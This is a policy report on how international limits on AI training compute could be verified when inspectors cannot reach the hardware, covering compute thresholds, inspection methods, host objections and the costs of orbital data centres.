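# Verifying limits on AI training without physical access to the hardware

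## What a limit on AI training would require a verifier to know

Verifying a limit on AI training means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to an agreed ceiling on the computing used to train its AI models. Several groups of researchers have drafted such ceilings, mostly to guard against catastrophes that more powerful models might cause. The drafts rely heavily on physical inspection of data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. It is less clear what a verifier could establish if inspectors could not get in, either because the host state refused or because the machines were in orbit. The answer depends largely on what the verifier needs to find out.

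### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model performs well, and the whole process is called a training run. Researchers count the arithmetic involved in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The total for a run is its compute. Training is done on specialised chips, and the largest models use thousands of them wired together in a data centre. Because many kinds of chip are in use, the policy literature often converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

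FLOP measthe total number of operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many operations hardware performs per second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the total serves as a proxy for what a model may be able to do, while the speed indicates what a cluster of chips could train. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or regulates training.

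One reason to limit the compute used in training, rather than what models can do, is that the alternatives are worse. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that compute is an indirect proxy for risk, but they reject tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because such tests cannot catch failures that nobody has thought of. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, whereas outsiders could check, now or fairly soon, how much compute is used and how it is split between training models and running them for users.

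The case for governing AI through compute rests on three properties, which Ansari (2026) sets out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is also quantifiable, and it is excludable, because a state can deny someone chips but not an idea or a copied file. The UN board adds that chip production is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

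A limit can be quantifiable without a rival being able to check it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and on clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari observes that both schemes relied on figures companies reported about themselves, and that neither jurisdiction had an independent technical means of confirming them. A regulator may be able to accept this because it can use courts and subpoenas, which a rival state cannot.

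### The thresholds on paper

Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison give numbers. One is Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal. The other three, all from 2025, are Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Cluster speed banned above | Cluster regulated above |
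|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

"Regulated" means licensed in Miotti and in Aguirre, and monitored in Scher. Scher and colleagues also ban post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP. The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is debatable. Koopmanschap and Barten record an outright ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues introduce 10²⁵ FLOP as a commonly cited ceiling whose crossing would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.

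The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and all of them are likely to become outdated soon. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold rise over fourteen years in the compute used to train top models. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and Ansari reports one recommendation to raise the EU's to 10²⁶ FLOP. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Lowering it is the bigger problem for a verifier, because each reduction brings smaller sites and more actors under the agreement.

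### A worked example

Suppose that an agreement bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and that a site holds 10,000 H100s. Assume, as a round figure, that each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s during training, which allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data. Then:

- 10,000 chips × 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the site
- 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s = 2.5×10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site would draw about 10 MW. They expect satellites to start missing data centres below roughly that size. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips would reach it in the same 29 days. Reaching a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a million chips running for 29 days, or 100,000 chips running for more than nine months.

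The presence of the 10,000 chips does not prove that anyone broke the limit, because they could spend the month answering users' questions or training several smaller models, which the limit allows. To determine whether a run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier needs to know how many chips worked on it, for how long, and whether any work on the same model took place elsewhere, none of which can be learned from a photograph of the building.

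A ceiling on speed requires a verifier to know less, because speed follows from the number and type of chips connected together. It can also delay a breach of a limit on total training compute. In Miotti and colleagues' scheme, a cluster running constantly at the permitted 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need at least three years to reach the banned total of 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's faster permitted cluster would reach it in under four months. Knowing only the chip count would therefore give a verifier fairly good assurance under Miotti and colleagues' limits, but much less under Aguirre's.

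### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They therefore divide the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go from the factory to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that no one has declared.

They are optimistic about controlling new chips, because production depends on so few companies. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, the parties could halt production. If this control held, the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, when the agreement began. They expect that search to be the first task to fail as thresholds are lowered, since a small data centre looks much like any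 other building with air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that the parties could keep monitored chips within the rules, but this depends heavily on their assumptions. The arrangement they treat as sufficient places every chip in a monitored facility, initially gives inspectors continuing physical access, and adds cameras and measurements of power and network use. If doubts remain, the operator cuts the power and the inspectors confirm that it stays cut. Without physical access, most of these measures would be lost, including the last resort, because someone still has to confirm that the machines are off. They also set aside sovereignty and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Their ranking of the tasks may therefore not hold for a site that nobody can enter.

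### Evidence, judgement and response

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting data, from verification, which is a judgement made at the political level about whether a party is complying. Everyday usage combines the two, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides the process further. A satellite image of large cooling towers beside a small building would be monitoring. Analysts would then interpret the image and might conclude, perhaps still with some doubt, that the building is a 10 MW data centre. Political leaders would decide whether the site breaks the treaty, and then how to respond.

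Enforcement, which includes both penalties and measures that prevent violations, is also separate from verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the two to parts of the tax system, where withholding tax from wages is enforcement and an audit is verification. The distinction matters for AI chips because some proposed designs would report what a chip had done, while others would prevent prohibited uses.

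Woolf writes that no treaty is completely verifiable. A verifier therefore needs a standard for how good the evidence must be. In the 1970s, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lenient and asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations that called for a political response. As described in Senate testimony, the two standards were much the same. A 1980s analysis published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that only the older standard could sustain a workable system.

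Applying the test to AI training raises two difficulties. The first is timing. The run in the worked example lasts 29 days and produces a model file that remains useful after the chips stop, so evidence that arrives on day 40 comes too late to prevent the run from finishing. The verifier would need either warning before the run, from the construction of the site or the gathering of the chips, or a response that still works once the model exists. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open. Many Cold War critics raised the same problem with missile treaties, arguing that they were worthless however closely the United States monitored compliance, because it would do nothing about the violations it found.

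The word "significant" is also difficult to apply to AI training. A compute threshold is a proxy for danger, and a run slightly above it need not produce a model much more dangerous than a run slightly below. The older test, as the SIPRI analysis points out, suited a doctrine in which small changes to large arsenals hardly mattered, while the stricter one suited a belief that marginal superiority was worth having. Governments that see AI as a race in which a narrow lead decides the outcome will probably want the stricter test, which is harder to meet from a distance.

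### What governments have agreed

No outcome reported from the US–Chinese summits of autumn 2026 limits training compute. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name can mislead, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

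Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. The agreement concerns the use of AI, so a verifier of training would learn nothing from it. In the same week, the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Compute is attractive to limit because one state can withhold it from another, but the US is already using that power in the rivalry that an agreement would have to contain. Trump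 and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Negotiators also could not borrow a working arrangement from the nuclear field, because the last arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers has expired without a successor. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the skills needed to negotiate the next treaty may fade while talks are stalled.

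### Three places for the same chips

The computing power in the worked example, 10,000 H100-equivalents, could be in any of three hypothetical places. The first is an open site, a data centre on the ground that its host has declared and lets inspectors enter. The second is a closed site, the same declared building but with a host that admits nobody. The verifier knows the address and can look at the roof, but cannot directly count the chips or learn what they are computing. The third is a group of satellites that carries the chips and that the verifier's staff cannot reach after launch. Engineering and cost would determine whether anyone could build an orbital data centre of that size or would want to train a model on it. In all three cases, the verifier at least knows that the chips exist. Undeclared sites, where the verifier does not know even that, fall under the search for hidden capacity.

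## What inspectors do on site, and what is lost without them

A verifier has physical access if its staff can reach the hardware, examine it or take samples of it. A host can grant this access by degrees. With permanent presence, inspectors stay at the site or keep cameras and sensors running there. With periodic access, they visit on a schedule, or at short notice when someone suspects a violation. Arms control treaties have provided for both. A host could also allow only a single visit before the site begins operating, during which inspectors examine the building and perhaps attach devices to the chips, or it could allow no access at all.

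Four groups of researchers published verification designs in 2024 and 2025. All of the designs rely heavily on access, but the groups expect different technology to be available alongside it.

### Four designs

An early paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), sorts ten methods by whose permission each one needs. Five need none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the state to grant access. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need rules on how manufacturers build the hardware, and more research. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors with suitable expertise already exist, but nobody has settled what standards those inspectors would enforce. The researchers add that an ordinary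 inspection can establish how big a data centre is, but inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to catch a forbidden training run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a harder opponent, states prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating. It also assumes that the political will to stop them resembles the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. For each of several dozen methods, they estimate how feasible it is and how long it would take to design and put in place. They call these estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. Overall, they judge that verification is probably feasible, even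 at short notice, but that most of the methods would need years of development.

The difficulty of combining methods occupied Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. A verifier has to check that declared work is what the operator claims and that it follows the rules. It also has to check that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers", each meant to cover all four tasks on its own:

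- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation. The paper concludes that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research advances considerably. It also considers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below that scale, since 1,000 chips could reach it in 29 days.

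Harack, Trager and colleagues start from the most pessimistic premises. Their *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. On these assumptions, they judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

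That favourable forecast rests on two designs. In both, the host's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that reveal nothing about the data but let the host prove later that it has not swapped the data for something else. The host then submits the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. Software there checks the data against the rules and releases only the result. In one design the commitments come from security features that some AI chips already have, and in the other from new hardware in the network. Both designs assume that the parties inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously, so the forecast does not apply to a closed site.

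### Counting chips and checking for tampering

Inspectors' most basic job is to count chips. Operators would register their chips, and inspectors would visit to check that a random sample was at its registered location. The sample can be fairly small. If 500 of the 10,000 chips in the worked example had disappeared, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 had disappeared, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. The chips would need identifiers that are hard to fake, because ordinary serial numbers would not satisfy a suspicious verifier.

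Checking a sample of registered chips cannot reveal unregistered ones elsewhere on the site. To address this, Baker and colleagues borrow a practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit facilities during construction to confirm that the building matches its declared design. Inspectors could also compare the power a site draws with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart think this comparison would be difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

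An inspectors' count of chips is also reliable only for the day they make it. To rely on it a month later, the verifier needs continuity of knowledge, which means an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or changed the chips. Inspectors can keep this record with seals or cameras, or by staying on site. One proposal is to watch the entrances through which equipment must pass. Another is to point cameras at the chips, which would also show whether anyone had altered the wiring.

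Inspectors would look for signs that someone had opened a server or modified a chip. Tamper-evident packaging, such as a seal, shows that someone has interfered, but a person or a camera generally has to check it. Tamper-proof packaging would disable the chip when someone broke in, so it could work without anyone watching. Scher and Thiergart judge tamper-evident packaging to be more feasible, but it is less useful to a verifier who cannot return to check it.

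Even permanent inspectors could not establish whether the manufacturer built a hidden function into a chip, though they can find out whether anyone has interfered with it since it arrived. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip once it has been made, except perhaps by techniques that destroy it. Baker and colleagues suggest dismantling a random sample of chips and overseeing the factory, which moves part of the inspection away from the data centre.

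### Measuring what the chips do

Inspectors can count chips to establish what a site could do. To learn what it is doing, they could install power meters, or taps that record a sample of the data passing between chips. The host would reasonably fear that these devices were spying tools. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, openly published designs, that the host take some of the devices apart, and that the devices have no internet connection. To assure the verifier that the host hasn't tampered with them, the devices would sit in tamper-evident cases that inspectors open at random. Giving every chip its own sensor would take millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

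Power readings are easier to interpret if inspectors have seen the work once. In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator runs its usual permitted workloads while an inspector reads the code and records the power and network use. Later readings that match these records suggest that the chips are still doing the same work, and the inspector does not need to see the code again until the work changes. Without this baseline, Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-funded state could defeat this kind of measurement at modest cost.

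They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. When many groups of chips train one model together, each group processes some data, calculates how the model's numbers should change, and exchanges those changes with the others. Groups that merely answer users' questions need to exchange only text. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difference with Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained using groups of 128 H100s:

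- 405 billion numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 810 GB to send at each training step
- 810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds per step ≈ 131 GB per second in each direction
- answering questions: about 85 KB of text per second

Training in this way therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication. Methods for training across distant sites reduce the need, and Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, to about 13 MB per second. As an illustration, they suggest a cap of 125 KB per second, which would leave room for text but slow training about 100-fold. Loading the model onto the chips under this cap would take about 75 days, so the operator would need occasional periods of faster connection.

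This method requires no new chips or access to anyone's code, but inspectors would have to check the cables to confirm that the slow connection was the only one, and cameras would have to show that it remained so. Better methods of distributed training could also force the parties to change the cap, or make it useless.

### Rerunning work, and switching chips off

A more direct check is to repeat some of the computation. The operator keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier selects short segments of the run, starts each from a saved copy and checks whether the declared computation produces the next one. Repeating these segments takes much less compute than the original run, but it requires the information that a developer most wants to keep secret.

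The rerun therefore has to happen on a machine that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' arrangement, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips so that it can trust the results. The host controls everything around them. To ensure that only the agreed amount of information gets out, it monitors communications, checks people as they leave, and may surround the room with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The machine can be away from the inspected site, but someone from each side must have physical access to it.

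Even a perfect rerun shows only that a declared run took place. To show that no other large run did, the verifier must add up all the verified work and check whether enough chip time remains for a violation. This sum is inexact because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator honestly declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may have involved 1.5×10²⁵. At the rate in the worked example, the difference is about two weeks of work by the whole site.

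Switching the chips off avoids these problems, but it also stops any useful work they were doing. Scher and Thiergart think that power measurements, together with knowledge of any generators on site, could probably confirm that a whole data centre was off, and that thermal imaging might help. If only some of the chips are supposed to be off, the verifier would usually want cameras or a visit, perhaps to see that those chips had been taken out of their racks and stacked on a table.

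### Methods by access needed

The table sorts the main methods by the access they require. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates unless another name appears, and they include the time needed to put each method in place.

| Method | Access to the site | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips against a register | Continuing: repeated visits | Under 1 year |
| Watching entrances and exits | Continuing: staff or cameras | Under 2 years |
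| Capping connections between groups of chips | Continuing: visits and cameras | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident seals and packaging | Continuing: a visit to fit them, then checks | 1–5 years |
| Power meters and network taps | Continuing: a visit to fit them, then random checks | 1–3 years for sensors; perhaps several months for off-chip devices (Harack and colleagues) |
| Rerunning declared work | Continuing: use of a jointly secured machine, on or off site | 1–5 years; 1–6 for the machine |
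| Recognising work by its power signature | One visit with sight of the code, repeated if the work changes; sensors remain | Under 2 years |
| Security processor added to each chip or server, in a tamper-proof enclosure | One visit to fit it | 2–5 years |
| Checking the building against its design | Visits during construction | No estimate (Baker and colleagues) |
| Location reports from chips | None, if the chips are secure | 2–4 years |
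| Confirming that a whole site is off | Possibly none | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | None to the hardware, but the host must let staff talk | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers, spies and satellite images | None | Under 1 year |

The methods that need no access mostly establish where chips are or whether a building is drawing power. Of these methods, only espionage or insiders who talk could reveal what the chips are computing, which a verifier must know to check a limit on training compute. Harack and colleagues similarly consider the methods a state can use on its own valuable for spotting undeclared sites, but doubt that even espionage could supply reliable, continuing knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centres.

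### Can access make up for immature technology?

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that greater access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. The claim is convincing for locating chips. Inspectors could begin counting soon, whereas chips that report their location securely enough to convince a rival are at least two years away. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work likewise says that in-person inspection could start almost immediately but would require a tighter and more detailed agreement.

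The claim also holds, though less clearly, for checking what chips compute. Inspectors who read the code need no new hardware, but they learn the host's secrets and may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running.

Without inspectors on site, the verifier loses their findings and also the protection that their presence gave to other methods. It then needs the technology to be mature, probably more mature than at an open site, because the host has the chips to itself for as long as it likes. Scher and Thiergart think that existing AI chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and they suggest physical monitoring as one remedy.

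Without inspectors on site, a regime built on Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification would be left with one or two ways of catching a violation. The on-chip layer needs random inspections when the chips are at best tamper-evident. The two layers of external devices need someone to install and check them. Interviews need the host's consent. Whistleblower programmes can operate without that consent, but they work better if verifiers regularly meet employees in person. Only national intelligence would be largely unaffected, and Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear.

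A single visit might recover some of this. The most ambitious proposal is the added security processor, which its proponents call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Inspectors would enclose it with the AI chip in a tamper-proof box, where it would monitor or restrict the chip's work. If it worked as hoped, the verifier would not need to know where the chip was. But verification would then depend entirely on a box that nobody could return to examine.

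Another possibility is to fill a site with chips that can run models but cannot usefully train them. Inspectors could then largely rule out training there by visiting to confirm the chip type. MIRI notes that the market for chips specialised in running models has grown since 2024, but thinks a determined state might manage to train on them anyway, so the chips would have to be designed specifically to prevent training.

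The estimates of these waiting times assume a large effort backed by governments, so the waits will not shorten on their own. The funding that Baker and colleagues list is far smaller than the billions spent by the opponents in these scenarios. It includes $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

### Why a host might refuse

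Secrecy is the strongest motive for refusing inspections. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models or a government's military work, and Scher and Thiergart imagine futures in which AI code is as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues treat this as the central political difficulty for some agreements, because the openness needed to prove compliance may also make a state less secure.

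Inspections can be designed to reveal less, which partly answers the concern about secrecy. Counting chips reveals much less than examining the code, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Hosts could escort inspectors and keep AI data centres away from military installations, so that a visit to one did not expose the other. The trusted machine could check the code and report only whether the work complied. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of using AI auditors, whose memories could be erased, unlike those of human inspectors.

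These replies are reasonable, but they are weakest on checking computations, where the objection is strongest. Counting chips is nearly ready and not very intrusive, but checking computations without exposing them depends on the trusted machine, which may be six years away. Until then, a host that cares about secrecy would have to choose between showing inspectors its code and leaving them unsure what its chips are doing.

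A government may also object to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, even if they learn nothing. Inspections depend on the consent of the state under suspicion, and Wasil and colleagues warn that this could give it time to hide a violation. Short-notice visits and a permanent presence reduce that risk, but they require the state to concede more. Inspectors from a third country might be easier to accept, although Baker and colleagues doubt that an international body would match the intelligence capabilities of a major power. They also observe that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would put pressure on a state that agreed to inspections and later refused them, but not on one that never agreed.

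The cost of inspection grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, roughly the size of the site in the worked example. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW, or about 1,000 H100s, would bring in thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. Many of these contain no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm that. The usual proposal is to gather AI chips into fewer places, where companies could still own them and use them remotely. This would help inspectors, but governments would have to put their most valuable computers where their rivals can find them.

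Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres built into containers, for hosts such as militaries that could not accept this. The parties would verify and monitor the containers, which the owner could move to undisclosed locations. The verifier would then know what hardware a container held but not where it was, and would depend on whatever equipment the inspectors had fitted before it left.

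## Remote and orbital data centres: what exists and whether training could move there

"Remote" often means that a data centre is far away or in another state's jurisdiction. It can also mean that nobody can physically reach the machines. In a less usual sense, a container is remote if its owner can move it without telling anyone.

Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle for a verifier than distance, which causes little trouble by itself because inspectors can travel. Companies can rent chips over the internet, so a Chinese developer could train a model on chips in a third country without importing any. Controls on shipments to China would not stop this. The US rule of November 2026 restricts the arrangement by covering chips that Chinese firms use through overseas data centres.

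A state that controls the supply of chips can put pressure on the companies that buy and operate them. A treaty verifier would find remote training harder to deal with, since inspectors could examine every data centre in China and find no trace of a run that a Chinese customer carried out abroad. The host country or the company operating the chips would have to tell them who the customer was. The parties would also have to decide whether the run counted against the customer's state or the host's.

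Satellites are the clearest case of machines that nobody can reach. The host of a closed site could decide to admit inspectors, but a satellite's operator could not, because even its own technicians cannot get to the chips. Whether anyone could train a large model on a satellite is a separate question from whose law applies to it and whether inspectors could examine it before launch.

### What is in orbit and what is planned

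Very little AI hardware has reached orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in 2025, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026), a study of costs and engineering. By May 2026, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites and had used them to run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some other satellites carry small AI systems for tasks such as discarding cloudy photographs before sending the rest to Earth.

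No frontier-scale training run is known to have taken place in orbit. At the rate assumed in the worked example, Starcloud's one H100 would need more than nine months to reach 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in any of the proposals, and about 790 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The Three-Body satellites ran a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) still described orbital data centres as "visions or reported plans".

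The largest plan is SpaceX's. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised the company to launch up to one million satellites as data centres, under the name Starmind. According to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds intermediate targets of 10% by 2035 and half by November 2038, but notes that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. The company has about 11,000 satellites in orbit today. Twice a year it must tell the FCC how many Starmind satellites it has deployed, how many are communicating with Earth and how many it has retired. Those figures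 would help a verifier count the satellites but would not show what they were computing.

The chips for the first Starmind satellites are also still on the ground. In August, Nvidia (2026) said that the first generation would carry an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips that operate as one system. On 1 December, Nvidia (2026) announced the space version, Kyber Galaxy, which it is designing with SpaceX. Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026) reports that it fits the 72 chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the normal size, and that the first launch is due in 2027. Nvidia was already working with several other space companies, including Starcloud, when it announced an earlier space module in March, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026).

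In its announcement, Nvidia promotes Kyber Galaxy for running models and processing images of the Earth, not for training large models. Its capacity still matters for a limit on training, because even if each of the new chips counted as only one H100, about 139 such satellites would carry the 10,000 H100-equivalents of the worked example. That is a tiny part of a constellation of a million satellites.

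Google announced its own plan, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. Its satellites would carry TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, and fly in formation a kilometre or less apart.

### The price of sunlight

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cites abundant solar energy and cooling by radiation as the attractions of orbit. Solar energy matters more to the economics. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit follows the line between day and night around the Earth, so it stays in almost constant sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. It also needs little battery storage. But the operator has to pay to launch all the equipment.

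The comparison therefore depends mostly on the launch price, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 per kilogram today. At about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as continuous off-grid solar power on the ground. At about $100, a whole orbital data centre would cost about as much as one on Earth. At $50, power in orbit would be cheaper than power from any current source on the ground.

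Forethought's estimates for one gigawatt of computing, about a hundred times the size of the worked example, are as follows:

| Scenario | Launch price per kg | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | none | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off-grid, relying on batteries | none | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, off-grid, solar with gas backup | none | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion |
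| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Every scenario includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware, which costs the same in orbit as on the ground. This limits how much an operator could save by moving. Even in the optimistic case, orbit is only about 18% cheaper than the cheapest ground option, and that case assumes engineers can make the equipment 54% lighter than the equivalent used on the ground.

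A more sceptical analysis comes from Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, starts from weight. He estimates that a satellite would weigh 34–59 kg for each kilowatt it delivered to its computers. The buildings, power supply and cooling that it would replace on the ground cost $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt. Taking 40 kg as a representative weight, the most that an operator could spend and still break even is:

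- $10,000 ÷ 40 kg = $250 per kg
- $40,000 ÷ 40 kg = $1,000 per kg

That allowance has to cover building the satellite as well as launching it, and leaves nothing for communications, operations or early failures. The advertised price of a launch on Falcon 9, SpaceX's most-used rocket, is by itself between 3.4 and 13.5 times the allowance. Turyshev considers orbital computing credible in the near term for processing data that satellites collect, or as an addition to communications networks. He thinks it could compete in general computing for users on Earth only if costs were very low, satellites lasted a long time and stayed busy, and little data had to travel to and from the ground.

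The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, since both find orbit too expensive at today's prices and both allow that much cheaper launches could change this. The main uncertainty between them is the cost of building the satellites. If launches cost $100 per kilogram, Turyshev's limit leaves $150–900 per kilogram for construction. Forethought's figures for solar arrays like those on SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites work out at about $68 per kilogram, well below that. But solar arrays are probably among the cheaper parts of a data-centre satellite, and Forethought acknowledges that no production line for space-rated data-centre hardware exists.

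### Dependence on one launch company

Forethought expects only SpaceX's Starship to reach these prices soon. The saving would come from reusing each rocket. Forethought estimates that launches would cost about $93 per kilogram if each Starship flew ten times, and about $51 if each flew 25 times. By early 2026, Starships had made 11 flights in total. SpaceX had recovered and reflown a booster, the lower half of the rocket, but had not yet recovered the upper half, which has to survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C. In Nvidia's December announcement, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, still described full reuse as something yet to be achieved.

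Starship's competitors are several years behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 150–200 for Starship, and the company has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. China's Long March 9, which would carry 150 tonnes, is unlikely to fly before 2030. The US aviation regulator has also capped Starship at 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Forethought thinks the cap would have to rise at least 35-fold before orbit could hold a substantial share of the world's computing.

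Forecasts vary accordingly. Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought considers three to five years plausible if Starship stays on schedule, and doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 GW during 2031, after about 100 GW of new data centres have been built on the ground. In its fast scenario, 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought is especially unsure of these dates because there are few precedents.

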